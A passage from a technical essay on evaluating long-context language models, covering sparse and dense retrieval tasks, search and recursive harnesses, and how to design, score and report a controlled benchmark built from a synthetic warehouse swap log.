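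Their needle test is harder than the usual one because the model has to find the right label among several hidden in unrelated documents, then solve the small question attached to it. Scores ranged from 5% to 74%, so the test avoided the saturation that weakened the plain needle test in HELMET. In both studies the harder retrieval tests were the better predictors, so the two agree more than their conclusions suggest.

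Oolong's low correlation of 0.17 is weak evidence against dense tests. Xiao and colleagues compared only 11 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. Several of the models write out long reasoning and may, like DeepSeek-R1, have run out of room on Oolong. If so, the Oolong ranking would depend on which models finish and wouldn't match a ranking on multiple-choice questions. The realistic benchmarks may also be mostly sparse, in which case a sparse test should predict them best.

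Xiao and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B on about 4,000 of their synthetic problems, with inputs of at most 24K tokens, and its average over six long-context benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. Training on the synthetic skills therefore improved performance elsewhere, which a correlation alone couldn't show. Because they trained on all the skills together and the six benchmarks include MRCR, we can't tell from the average which skill helped or how much of the gain was on natural documents.

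## What changes when the model may search, run code or call itself

Most of the experiments so far put the whole text in the model's context and give it no tools. Many products instead keep the text in files, where the model can search it, run code on it or hand pieces of it to other models. Developers call the software that organizes this a harness.

Tools can also help show what a benchmark requires. If a model does as well with a few retrieved passages as with the whole text, the task was probably sparse in practice, even if its designers meant it to be dense. If a short program solves the task, as Lee's parser did with the swap logs, a high score from a model that can run code is no evidence that the model read the text.

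Comparing a model's score with a search tool to its score with the full text does not by itself show whether the relevant information is sparse or dense. The scores can match because the model already knew the answers, or because the full text didn't fit in its context window, which lowered the full-text score. A model with a search tool can also fail a sparse task because the tool missed a passage.

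### Thirteen benchmarks with a short context

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could manage with contexts of 8K to 48K tokens on thirteen benchmarks. For the seven benchmarks with long inputs, the baseline put the full text in the prompt, while the short-context version gave the model only the question and a list of files. The model could search the files with shell commands and read passages of up to 8,000 characters. When a conversation neared its limit, the model wrote a brief note on what it had found and what remained to do, then started again with only the task and the note, a step known as compaction.

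| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full text | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.6 Sol, full text | GPT-5.6 Sol, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG (several reports, cases or papers) | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Plain needle test | 60.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| RULER, 256K and 500K | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
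| Counting-Stars (32 scattered numbers) | 65.1% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 81.2% |
| BABILong (short facts hidden in books) | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |

The search runs had a limit of 16K tokens, except on the plain needle test, where it was 48K.

Short contexts were enough for these questions, and the models read little. As the documents in LongBench v2 and LOONG grew longer, the total length of Opus's conversations stayed in about the same range. For one AA-LCR question, the model searched files totalling about 404,000 characters for phrases such as "infringement notices", then read a 28-line passage containing the industries and figures it needed. By this test, relevant information is mostly sparse in the three sets of real documents, which is consistent with the low density that Qin and colleagues measured.

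The large gains over the baseline are weaker evidence that a short context is better than a long one. Opus 4.5 has a 200K window, which is too small for either length of RULER. GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of over a million tokens, but its 80% on plain needles is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect retrieval scores in LEAPS. Scores of exactly 60% and 80% would make sense if the test used five lengths and every run at the longest ones failed.

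The models also wrote much more when they searched. On LOONG, Opus wrote roughly 200 tokens per question with the full text and about 4,200 with search. On LongBench v2, it wrote about the same amount either way, and the two scores were nearly equal.

RULER's word-frequency tasks are dense, but a model with a shell can solve them in a short context without reading the list, because a one-line command can count every word in a file.

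#### Where a short context fell behind

The other six benchmarks are agent tasks, in which the context fills up with the model's own actions. On most of them, frequent compaction raised or lowered scores by only a few points. But on FRAMES, where each question combines facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, both models scored lower at every limit, Opus by 1.3 to 3.7 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.5 to 3.3.

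Some open models did much worse. On a set of software repairs, a 16K limit cut Qwen 3 Coder Next's score from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions. Step 3.7 Flash fell from 70.0% to 56.6%, while Qwen 3.6 27B fell only from 68.6% to 65.0%.

Belcak and colleagues also describe a case in which compaction must fail. An agent uses a tool to toss a coin many times and later has to report the outcome of one particular toss. No note of fixed length can hold every outcome. A full log that the agent can search solves the problem, because the agent needs to find only one line. *PRO-LONG* (2026), which adds such a log to coding agents, distinguishes "accessed" information, which is in the context window, from "accessible" information, which the model can reach only through tools.

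Searching a log helps much less if the answer depends on the model's judgment of every entry. The thirteen benchmarks don't include Oolong or its variant with pairs, so their results don't settle that case. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may still benefit from a long context.

At list prices, search cut the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol on the needle test from $56.00 to $0.80 but raised the cost of running it on LongBench v2 from $79.20 to $90.20. The paper's larger savings estimates assume that providers would charge less for short contexts.

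### When the retriever misses something

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, got much worse results from a simpler search. Their retriever cut the text into pieces, ranked them by how close they were in meaning to the question, and passed the top few to the model. The model had to return its answer with the numbers of the lines it relied on, which lets a researcher tell whether the evidence was missing or the model failed to use it.

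One set of questions draws on 609 news articles, and each answer needs two to four facts from different articles. When the retriever returned ten pieces of text, they included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but every needed fact for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from those pieces, and 86% when it instead received every article with a needed fact plus 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total.

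That comparison isn't quite fair, because the long text was guaranteed to contain the evidence, while the retriever had to find it among all 609 articles. It also covers only 50 questions. A fairer test, with only 38 questions, gave both methods the same 11 research papers for each question. All five models still scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher with the full papers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Needle tests show most directly how a poor retriever can make a sparse task look dense. Banerjee and colleagues placed NoLiMa's needles in books of various lengths and measured how much text the retriever had to return to include all the evidence. For questions with two steps of association, it needed about 1,900 characters out of 10,000 and 202,000 out of a million. That is about a fifth of the text in both cases, although the answer depends on only one or two sentences.

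The agents that Belcak and colleagues tested had a large advantage over this retriever because they could search again after reading. If the first passage names a company and the second describes its founder, an agent can read the company's name and then search for it, but a retriever that ranks everything against the original question can't. Testing with a single round of retrieval will therefore make tasks with dependent lookups look denser than they are.

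#### Evidence that the model didn't need

Asking a model for line numbers can also reveal that a task requires less text than its designers thought. One needle states that Stuart is vegan, and the question asks who can't eat brandade, a dish made with fish. Another version adds a second sentence that links brandade to his diet. GPT-4o cited sentences like the one about Stuart 71.3% of the time but the linking sentences only 20.9%. A model that already knows what is in brandade can answer without the linking sentence.

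When the second sentence contradicted general knowledge, most models did worse. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 28% to 8%, and GLM-5.2's from 79% to 72%. This suggests the models had been relying partly on what they already knew, though contradictory text may also be harder to reason about.

### Recursive language models

Search works well when the needed text is small and easy to name. For dense tasks, Zhang and colleagues let a model write programs that call other models. Their method, the recursive language model, works like this:

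1. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives the question and basic facts about the text, such as its length, but not the text itself.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, search it or split it up.
3. That code can call a language model on any piece. A loop can make hundreds of such calls and save the replies in variables.
4. The session runs the code and returns a shortened printout, so long results don't fill the main model's context.
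5. The model writes more code until it stores a final answer, which the harness returns. The answer can be longer than anything the model could write itself.

Recursion depth limits how the code can call models. At depth 0, the code can't call any model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models. At depth 2, the models it calls get their own Python sessions and can make further calls.

A single needle gave this method little to improve on, since GPT-5 already found needles reliably in texts that fitted its window. The denser tasks left far more room:

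| Set-up | GPT-5, Oolong | GPT-5, Oolong-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, Oolong | Qwen3-Coder, Oolong-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the prompt | 44.0% | 0.1% | 36.0% | 0.1% |
| Depth 0 | 36.0% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 17.3% |
| Depth 1 | 56.0% | 58.0% | 48.0% | 23.1% |
| Depth 2 | 56.5% | 65.5% | 26.0% | 19.0% |
| Depth 3 | 58.0% | 76.0% | 32.0% | 21.1% |

The Oolong texts had 131K tokens and the Oolong-Pairs texts 32K. With GPT-5 as the main model, the calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

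The depth-0 row is the most useful for diagnosis. On Oolong-Pairs, code alone raised GPT-5 from 0.1% to 43.9%, so a large part of the original difficulty must have been something other than reading the lines. On Oolong, code alone didn't help GPT-5. Oolong requires judging what each line is about, and without calls to a model the programs used keywords instead. The two sets have only 50 and 20 questions, so small differences mean little.

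### Pairs, and the shortcut through them

Oolong-Pairs uses one of Oolong's datasets, a list of general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number. A model must sort the questions into six categories, such as places or numbers, and list every pair of users that meets some condition. In half of the 20 tasks, both users must meet the same condition, such as having asked about a number or a place, while in the other half the two users must meet different conditions.

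Zhang and colleagues ask for a list because many questions about pairs have a shortcut when the answer is only a count. If $m$ users meet a shared condition, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

If instead $a$ users meet one condition, $b$ meet the other and $c$ meet both, it is

$$ab - \frac{c(c+1)}{2}$$

In either case, a reader judges each user once and never has to examine pairs. This shortcut fails when the question asks for the full list, because the answer grows with the number of pairs. In one recorded run, the model counted 131 qualifying users in a 787-line text, which makes 8,515 pairs. At ten tokens a pair, that list would be more than twice as long as the text.

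The amount of reading still grows only linearly, as with the pairs of damaged boxes in the warehouse log, because every condition in the 20 tasks concerns one user at a time. In the recorded run, Qwen3-Coder took advantage of this by sending the lines to other models in batches of 100 and then pairing the users in a loop. Finding pairs of users who had asked the same thing in different words would require comparing their questions with each other.

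A system can also fail after it has finished reading. In this run, Qwen3-Coder had a complete list in a variable, but it repeated the whole process several times and finally gave a different, wrong answer.

Instructions can also reveal the shortcut. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), one harness's prompt tells the model to classify the records, compute the pairs and write the complete list. A score obtained with that prompt doesn't show whether the model could have found this method on its own.

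### Does deeper recursion help?

GPT-5's score on Oolong-Pairs rose with each added level of recursion, from 58.0% at depth 1 to 76.0% at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder's score on Oolong fell beyond depth 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's coding errors, which multiply when the models it calls also write code.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the study with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, using 20 questions for each condition.

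| Set-up | DeepSeek, needle | Kimi, needle | DeepSeek, Oolong | Kimi, Oolong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the prompt | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Depth 1 | 85.0% | 90.0% | 42.1% | 60.0% |
| Depth 2 | 70.0% | 90.0% | 33.7% | 55.0% |

Recursion made a trivial needle task harder for DeepSeek. One test asked about "special magic numbers" hidden in the text, and at recursion depth 2 the model answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126). It took 3.6 seconds per needle question with the full text, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

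Wang found that the unaided DeepSeek model had reached the right answers on Oolong but given them in long explanations instead of the required format, so its rise from 0% to 42.1% isn't strong support for recursion. Kimi's loss is more informative, but the Oolong texts in this study had at most 65K tokens, half the length in the original, and a model that can already handle a text has little to gain from splitting it.

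Theory doesn't clearly favour adding a few more levels of recursion either. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any fixed depth gives a model no more power than managing a single context by summarizing it. Only a depth that can grow with the problem adds power. The differences between depths 1, 2 and 3 therefore probably reflect how well particular models use the method with particular prompts.

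At depth 1, GPT-5 cost an average of $0.43 per Oolong question, compared with $0.14 for direct reading. The median run was cheaper than a direct call, but a few very long runs raised the average. Models also differ in how many calls they make. Qwen3-Coder made about 500 calls in its successful Oolong runs, whereas GPT-5 typically made around ten for a simple task.

### Same model, different harness

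Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LONGHARNESS BENCH*, designed four tasks to compare harnesses:

- People: in about 120K tokens of documents on 160 people, find the five who meet every condition.
- Memos: among 700 memos, find the 15 that conflict with facts stated elsewhere.
- Tracing: follow an eight-step computation through 320 shuffled records, where each result determines which record to look for next.
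- Programs: among 200 Python programs, find every pair that does the same thing.

They ran five models, reading directly and with four harnesses. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent give the model files and a shell, RLM is the recursive method, and ReAct provides search by meaning. Only a completely correct answer counted. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results:

| Harness | People | Memos | Tracing | Programs | Average | Cost per question |
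|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 44% | 94% | 44% | 60.0% | $0.82 |
| mini-swe-agent | 42% | 100% | 88% | 42% | 68.0% | $0.82 |
| RLM | 44% | 92% | 76% | 2% | 53.5% | $4.30 |
| ReAct | 32% | 6% | 82% | 52% | 43.0% | $1.93 |
| OpenCode | 56% | 10% | 96% | 0% | 40.5% | $2.90 |

In the memo task, a program can do work that seems to require reading. With mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.6 Sol collected the facts into a table and used a script to check them against one another. With OpenCode, it often reread the memos or had other model calls check overlapping batches. These runs mostly failed and cost more than five times as much.

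On the programs task, however, reading all 200 programs together worked far better than RLM, at a tenth of the price. RLM called models to work out what each program was for and sorted the programs into broad families. But the designers had filled each family with near copies that behave slightly differently, so RLM still had too many candidates to compare.

On Oolong's synthetic half, every harness outperformed direct reading, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 64% to between 70% and 86%. Oolong's items are independent, so almost any way of dividing the text works.

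### Testing a model or testing a system

When the models read the text directly, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 10.0% on the four tasks and Qwen3.8-27B scored zero. With the best harness for each model, Qwen reached 38.5% and Gemini 25.0%. Choosing the best harness after seeing the results can inflate the scores, but the reversal is large. A developer choosing between the two models would pick a different one depending on the test.

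Pham and colleagues conclude that long-context evaluations should score a model and its harness together and report the cost. People who use these products want a correct answer at a reasonable price, whether the model read a contract or searched it. A test that forbids tools may also penalize a model for failing at something it would never have to do, such as counting 10,000 words without running code. Belcak and colleagues go further and ask why developers should train models for long contexts at all.

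One reason to test unaided reading is that some text can't be parsed by any program. Lee's approach of parsing the swap logs, for example, failed on nearly all the real comments from issue trackers. A search also requires some idea of what to look for, and a reader of a novel may not know until chapter 30 that a remark in chapter 2 matters. Finally, when a system improves, we can't tell from its score alone whether the model reads better or the harness gives it less to read.

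The two sides disagree more about dense tasks than about sparse ones, where a good search tool leaves little to read. On Oolong, a harness divides the reading into short pieces rather than removing it, so the result still depends on how well the model reads each piece unaided. Text whose parts make sense only together is the harder case. The programs task is the closest to this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on it by reading everything directly than by using three of the four harnesses, although ReAct's semantic search beat direct reading by eight points.

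## Choices in designing a long-context benchmark

Most published long-context tests differ in several ways at once. RULER's word-counting tasks are denser than its needle tests, but they also have different wording, answers and scoring. A designer can avoid these extra differences by generating every task from one kind of log, much as StateBench derives four versions of an item from one source. The hypothetical design below extends the warehouse log and tests a model that reads the log without search or code.

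### One log in 36 versions

A warehouse has several aisles with ten shelves each. At the start, shelf 1 in every aisle holds box A, shelf 2 holds box B, and so on up to box J. Each line of the log records one swap:

`K4T (after R7Q): aisle 12, shelves 3 and 8 swap boxes`

The codes are random, and "after R7Q" names the previous swap in the same aisle. The question is always which box is on each of the ten shelves of one aisle at the end. At about 20 tokens a line, 400 lines make a text of 8K tokens, 1,600 lines make 32K and 6,400 lines make 128K. A script builds each item in four steps:

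1. Choose a length, and choose 25, 100 or 400 swaps per aisle. Every aisle gets the same number.
2. Draw the swaps for each aisle at random and link them with codes.
3. Mix the aisles' lines together, keeping each aisle's own swaps in order.
4. Pick an aisle for the question, replay its swaps and record the answer.

The number of aisles then sets the density:

| Swaps per aisle | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
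|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 aisles, 6.3% | 64 aisles, 1.6% | 256 aisles, 0.4% |
| 100 | 4 aisles, 25% | 16 aisles, 6.3% | 64 aisles, 1.6% |
| 400 | 1 aisle, 100% | 4 aisles, 25% | 16 aisles, 6.3% |

Across each row, the needed work stays the same while the number of unneeded lines increases. Down each column, the length stays the same while density and the number of swaps rise together, because no design can separate the two at a fixed length. Comparing different lengths helps, since density stays at 6.3% along the diagonal from top left to bottom right while the number of swaps grows from 25 to 400.

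The script varies order sensitivity by restricting which shelves can swap. In the paired version, shelf 1 swaps only with shelf 2, shelf 3 only with shelf 4, and so on. The final arrangement depends only on whether each pair swaps an odd or even number of times, so the order of the swaps doesn't affect the result. In the free version, any two shelves can swap, and the order matters. Both versions use the same wording, question and number of needed lines. But the free version also requires a reader to track more information, about 22 bits for ten boxes that can go anywhere, compared with 5 bits for five pairs.

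The script makes the free version non-sequential by shuffling each aisle's lines among the places they already occupy. As in the earlier shuffled log, the correct answer stays the same, but the reader has to follow the codes. Nine combinations of length and swaps, two kinds of swap and two arrangements give 36 conditions.

### Checking which lines the answer needs

A program can check the density figures by deleting a line, linking the swap after it to the swap before it, and replaying the log. If the answer changes, it depends on that line. Deleting any of the aisle's swaps in this log changes the answer. If $a$ stands for the swaps before the deleted one, $t$ for the deleted swap and $b$ for the swaps after it, an unchanged answer would mean that $a\,t\,b = a\,b$. Cancelling $a$ and $b$ from both sides would mean that $t$ moves nothing, which is impossible for a swap. Deleting a line about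 another aisle never changes the answer, so the percentages in the table are the exact shares of lines that the answer depends on.

Deletion can give the wrong result in other texts. If two lines state the same fact, deleting only one of them doesn't change the answer, even though the answer needs one of them. The program then has to delete both together.

The share of lines needed to answer a question can also depend on whether lines are deleted or altered to test them. Suppose half the lines of a log record damaged boxes and the question asks for the number of damaged boxes. Deleting a line about an undamaged box doesn't change the count, but changing "undamaged" to "damaged" raises it by one. The needed share is therefore 50% by deletion and 100% by alteration. Deletion counts only the lines the answer draws on, while alteration also counts the lines the reader has to rule out. The designer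 has to specify which alterations are allowed. If a line about a swap in aisle 9 could be changed to say aisle 12, that would change the answer to a question about aisle 12, and every line in every version would count as needed.

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) applied deletion to 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. In these puzzles, solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. They counted an example as essential if it was the only one to contain a word that a question needed, and 46 puzzles had at least one such example. The three models often answered correctly even when an essential example was deleted, perhaps from memory or by inferring the missing word from related forms.

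Majmudar and Filatova list four conditions for such a test: the task is self-contained, its parts can be removed one at a time, a program can work out which questions depend on which parts, and the answers are verified. The swap log meets all four. A famous novel fails the first, because a model may remember the plot.

### Controls

Each control below removes one possible explanation of a score.

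| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Give the model only the needed lines | The swaps are too hard at any length |
| Shuffle the lines of the paired version | Disorder lowers scores even when nobody has to follow the codes |
| Put the needed lines in one block, then scatter them | Their spread causes the drop, not their number |
| Put the question before the log, after it, or both | The model fails because it doesn't know what to look for |
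| Rewrite the log as code, a spreadsheet or people changing rooms | The result holds for only one wording |
| Search for the aisle number | Finding the needed lines takes more than matching a keyword |
| Run a one-pass program that stores ten boxes and one code | A task with the label "non-sequential" needs only one reading |
| Score random and constant answers | The model does no better than guessing |

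The first control is already part of the design, since removing the other aisles turns a 128K item with 400 swaps into an 8K item. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, show why this control matters. They moved a document containing the answer through ten positions among nine distractors, and tested each question with that document alone and without it. Their main Transformer scored 64.0% with the document alone and 9.1% without it, which provides a range for interpreting the scores at each position. Their smallest Transformer scored only 0.9% with the document alone, so it couldn't have shown an effect of position.

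The placement of the question can change the pattern of results. For one recurrent model, Behera and colleagues found no difference between having the answer at the start and in the middle when the question came after the documents, but the model did 10.3 points better with the answer at the start when the question came both before and after them. *LongReason* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning problems spread through longer texts, found that GPT-4o's performance declined significantly with length when the question came only at the start. A benchmark should therefore include a version with the question in both places.

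A keyword search of the swap log for "aisle 12" returns every needed line and nothing else, so a system with a search tool would face a short, dense log in every version. Oolong's game transcripts are harder to search. When Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 use keyword search and code for up to five steps, it scored about 16 points lower on one episode and about 18 points lower on two than when it read the transcripts directly. The five-step limit may account for some of that loss.

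The one-pass program should solve every version except the shuffled free swaps. Its memory has to be small, because a program that could store 25 lines would also solve the shuffled version with 25 swaps by collecting the lines and sorting them at the end.

### Scoring

The strictest rule gives credit only if all ten boxes are in the right places, which penalizes dense versions because errors compound over more swaps. A model that scores 95% with 25 swaps should score about 81% with 100 and 44% with 400, if its errors are independent and don't cancel, because $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ and $0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$. The number of swaps is constant across a row of the design, so compounding should not lower scores there unless the model also mistakes other aisles' swaps for the ones it needs.

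Giving credit for each correct shelf softens the penalty but helps guessers. In the free version, a random guess puts about 10% of the boxes on the right shelves. In the paired version each box has only two possible places, so a guesser who knows the pairs gets 50%. If $s$ is the score and $g$ the score from guessing, a common correction is

$$\frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

A raw score of 55% then becomes 50% in the free version but 10% in the paired one. Under the all-or-nothing rule, guessing scores about 3% in the paired version and almost zero in the free one, so the correction hardly matters.

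Partial credit for counts can reward a model that has read nothing. Oolong multiplies the credit by 0.75 for each unit of error. Suppose a model must count the items about sport in a list of 40, where each item has a one-in-five chance of being about sport. A model that always answers "8" is exactly right about 16% of the time but earns about 62% of the credit on average. With 640 items, always answering "128" earns about 25%. This 37-point drop looks like a failure to handle length. Bertsch and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the mix of categories from text to text. They also calculated a baseline that answers every counting question with the number of items divided by the number of categories.

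*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory for AI agents, sets its penalties so that guessing earns nothing on average. A wrong choice among six options costs 0.2 points, which cancels the one-in-six chance of gaining a point. When a model has to put $m$ items in order, RECON compares every pair:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order and $D$ the number in the wrong order. A random order scores zero on average, and swapping two neighbouring items lowers the score only slightly. Under exact match, that swap would score the same as a completely reversed list.

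#### Model judges

Summaries usually need a model as judge, and its mistakes shrink the differences between systems. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the correct claims and 10% of the incorrect ones. A system whose claims are 80% correct gets 78%, and one whose claims are 40% correct gets 44%, so a gap of 40 points becomes 34. If $t$ is the share of correct claims the judge accepts and $f$ the share of incorrect ones, the designer can recover the true share from the observed score $o$:

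$$s = \frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

Estimating $t$ and $f$ takes a sample of claims that people have checked. The sample should cover every length, because a judge may make different mistakes on summaries of longer texts. In HELMET's human checks, people agreed with the judge more on precision than on recall, so one error rate for both would have been misleading.

### The limit on written working

A model that reads every line correctly but runs out of output tokens scores zero, just like a model that can't follow the log. Verma measured this effect by running Qwen3-8B on 1,319 short school mathematics problems and changing only the output limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59.2% of its answers, so someone who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that the model could solve only about half the problems.

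If the limit cuts off a share $c$ of the answers, the score is

$$s = (1-c)\,a_f + c\,a_c$$

where $a_f$ is the accuracy of the finished answers and $a_c$ that of the others. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports 99.0% and 31.8% for these two on the same mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens. A model that is right 95% of the time when it finishes, but finishes only 40% of the items, scores 38% if its unfinished answers earn nothing. So does a model that finishes everything and is right 38% of the time.

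Token limits also affect models unequally. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off Qwen-3 32B on 59.7% of a set of hard science questions, but LLaMA-3.3 70B on only 0.5%. The paper therefore reports separate scores for all items, the items each model finished, and the items every model finished. A model's score on the items it finished is inflated because it tends to finish the easier ones. Using only the items that every model finished makes the comparison fairer but may leave too few items.

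*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models with output limits from 1K to 32K tokens and again with a limit of 256K. At 256K, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 4,844 tokens on average and Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote 18,099. Models that wrote less generally lost less accuracy when the limit was tight, so a ranking at one low limit partly measures brevity.

For the swap log, the designer can estimate how many reasoning tokens a model needs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 30 per swap in Lee's experiment, so 400 swaps would take about 12,000. A model that first picked out the right aisle could finish within a 16K limit. One that wrote something about each of the 6,400 lines in a 128K text would need 192,000 tokens at the same rate. Running each condition with limits of 16K, 64K and 256K would distinguish the two. If the score stops rising as the limit increases and nearly all answers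 finish, something other than the limit is causing the remaining errors. The benchmark's published results should include the limit, the share of answers that reached it and the accuracy of the rest.

### How many items each condition needs

With 50 items and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 points either way. The formula is unreliable for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals of this kind from 100 items contained the true value only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. If a model gets all 50 items right, the formula gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that allows for small samples. For 50 right out of 50, the Wilson interval runs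 from 93% to 100%.

Comparing two conditions takes more items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true scores of 80% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, a designer needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

items in each condition.

Matched items reduce this number. The ordered and shuffled versions of the free log contain the same swaps and have the same answer, so the designer can compare results item by item. Suppose the model gets 15% of the items right only when they are ordered and 5% right only when they are shuffled. The scores still differ by 10 points, but the term in brackets becomes $0.20 - 0.10^2 = 0.19$, so about 150 items are enough.

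Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formulas for such comparisons. In one of his examples, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 970 matched questions. Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation between runs is typically larger than the variation due to the choice of questions, so repeated answers are especially useful.

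#### Questions that share a text

Asking 25 questions about the same text saves money, because a provider can reuse the processed text, but it adds less information than 25 separate texts would. Oolong's 400 synthetic questions at each length come from only 16 texts. If results within a text have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 questions are worth about

$$\frac{400}{1 + 24 \times 0.1} \approx 118$$

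independent ones. Miller found that allowing for shared passages made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Using one log per question avoids the problem. A designer who estimates uncertainty by resampling should still keep all matched versions of a log together, as Behera and colleagues did with the ten positions of each question.

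#### Too many comparisons

The 36 conditions form 630 possible pairs. Even if no conditions truly differed, about 31 pairs would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A designer should therefore name a few comparisons in advance, such as free against paired swaps and ordered against shuffled lines, and treat any other differences as hypotheses to test later. It helps to reserve unused questions for those tests. Behera and colleagues, for example, explored their data with 800 questions and left another 1,855 untouched.

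The full design with 290 items per condition takes 10,440 prompts and about 585 million input tokens for each model. Running most controls on a few conditions keeps the cost down.

### Reporting a grid of scores

The table below shows invented scores for one model, with 290 items per condition and almost no unfinished answers. The designer set the threshold at 80% before running the test.

| Version | Swaps needed | 8K | 32K | 128K | Where it drops below 80% |
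|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, in order | 25 | 99% | 98% | 95% | Not by 128K |
| Paired, in order | 400 | 88% | 86% | 71% | Between 32K and 128K |
| Free, in order | 25 | 96% | 95% | 90% | Not by 128K |
| Free, in order | 400 | 51% | 47% | 30% | Already below at 8K |
| Free, shuffled | 25 | 93% | 74% | 38% | Between 8K and 32K |
| Free, shuffled | 400 | 22% | 9% | 2% | Already below at 8K |

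This model's "effective context length" could be 128K, 32K or less than 8K, depending on the row. At 8K, with free swaps in order, the score falls from 96% to 51% as the number of swaps rises from 25 to 400. Compounding the error rate at 25 swaps would give 52%, so there is no sign of further harm from density. With 25 shuffled swaps, the score falls from 93% to 38% as the text grows. The ordered version loses only 6 points over the same range, so the model's difficulty is following codes through a long text.

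Verma recommends reporting the length at which accuracy drops as a range between tested lengths. On the six-step tracking task, Qwen3-8B passed an 85% threshold at 2K tokens and failed at 16K, so its limit lies between the two. If a model passes at every length and the test stops at 28K, its limit is reported as "at least 28K". On the common-words task at 28K, Qwen3-8B got 27 of 30 right (90%), but the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%, so the model may or may not meet an 85% threshold.

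### Control, realism and the plain needle test

The swap log can be closely controlled because it is unlike most documents people read. As with Lee's room documents, a high score would therefore be weak evidence that a model can follow a contract through its amendments. Natural documents are closer to real use, but benchmark designers usually can't change their density without also changing the subject, wording or reasoning. A developer choosing a model for contracts should rely mainly on tests with contracts, but will need a controlled test like the swap log to find out why a model fails on them.

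One compromise is to invent text that reads naturally. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) builds both the needles and the haystack from artificial biographies, so the text is coherent and a program can still supply the answers. A designer could also have a language model rewrite each swap as a note from a warehouse worker. The notes would be harder to parse, but some might become ambiguous, which would make the recorded answer wrong. People would have to check a sample of individual notes to find out how often that happens.

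A plain needle test is still useful as a quick check for gross failures, such as software that silently cuts off the start of a long prompt. It is also useful for new model designs, which can't yet be assumed to pass. *Hardware-aligned Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-term Memory Access* (2025) tested small models with various kinds of attention and memory on passkey retrieval. Its own model had perfect accuracy at 64 million tokens, while most of the others fell to nearly zero at around 64K.

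The needle test is much less useful for tracking progress once a model passes it. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the report on a model with a window of over a million tokens, calls the test too simple to show whether training was improving it. The model's developers added a harder test that resembles MRCR, with conversations of up to about 2,000 exchanges.

A perfect needle score also can't rule out small losses in accuracy. Verma measured a model's accuracy on a short task with and without compressing the data it stores about earlier tokens. Accuracy was 91.95% without compression and 90.78% with it, a difference small enough to be noise. The model found a single needle at 8K tokens every time in both cases, so the needle test couldn't help determine whether the loss was real.
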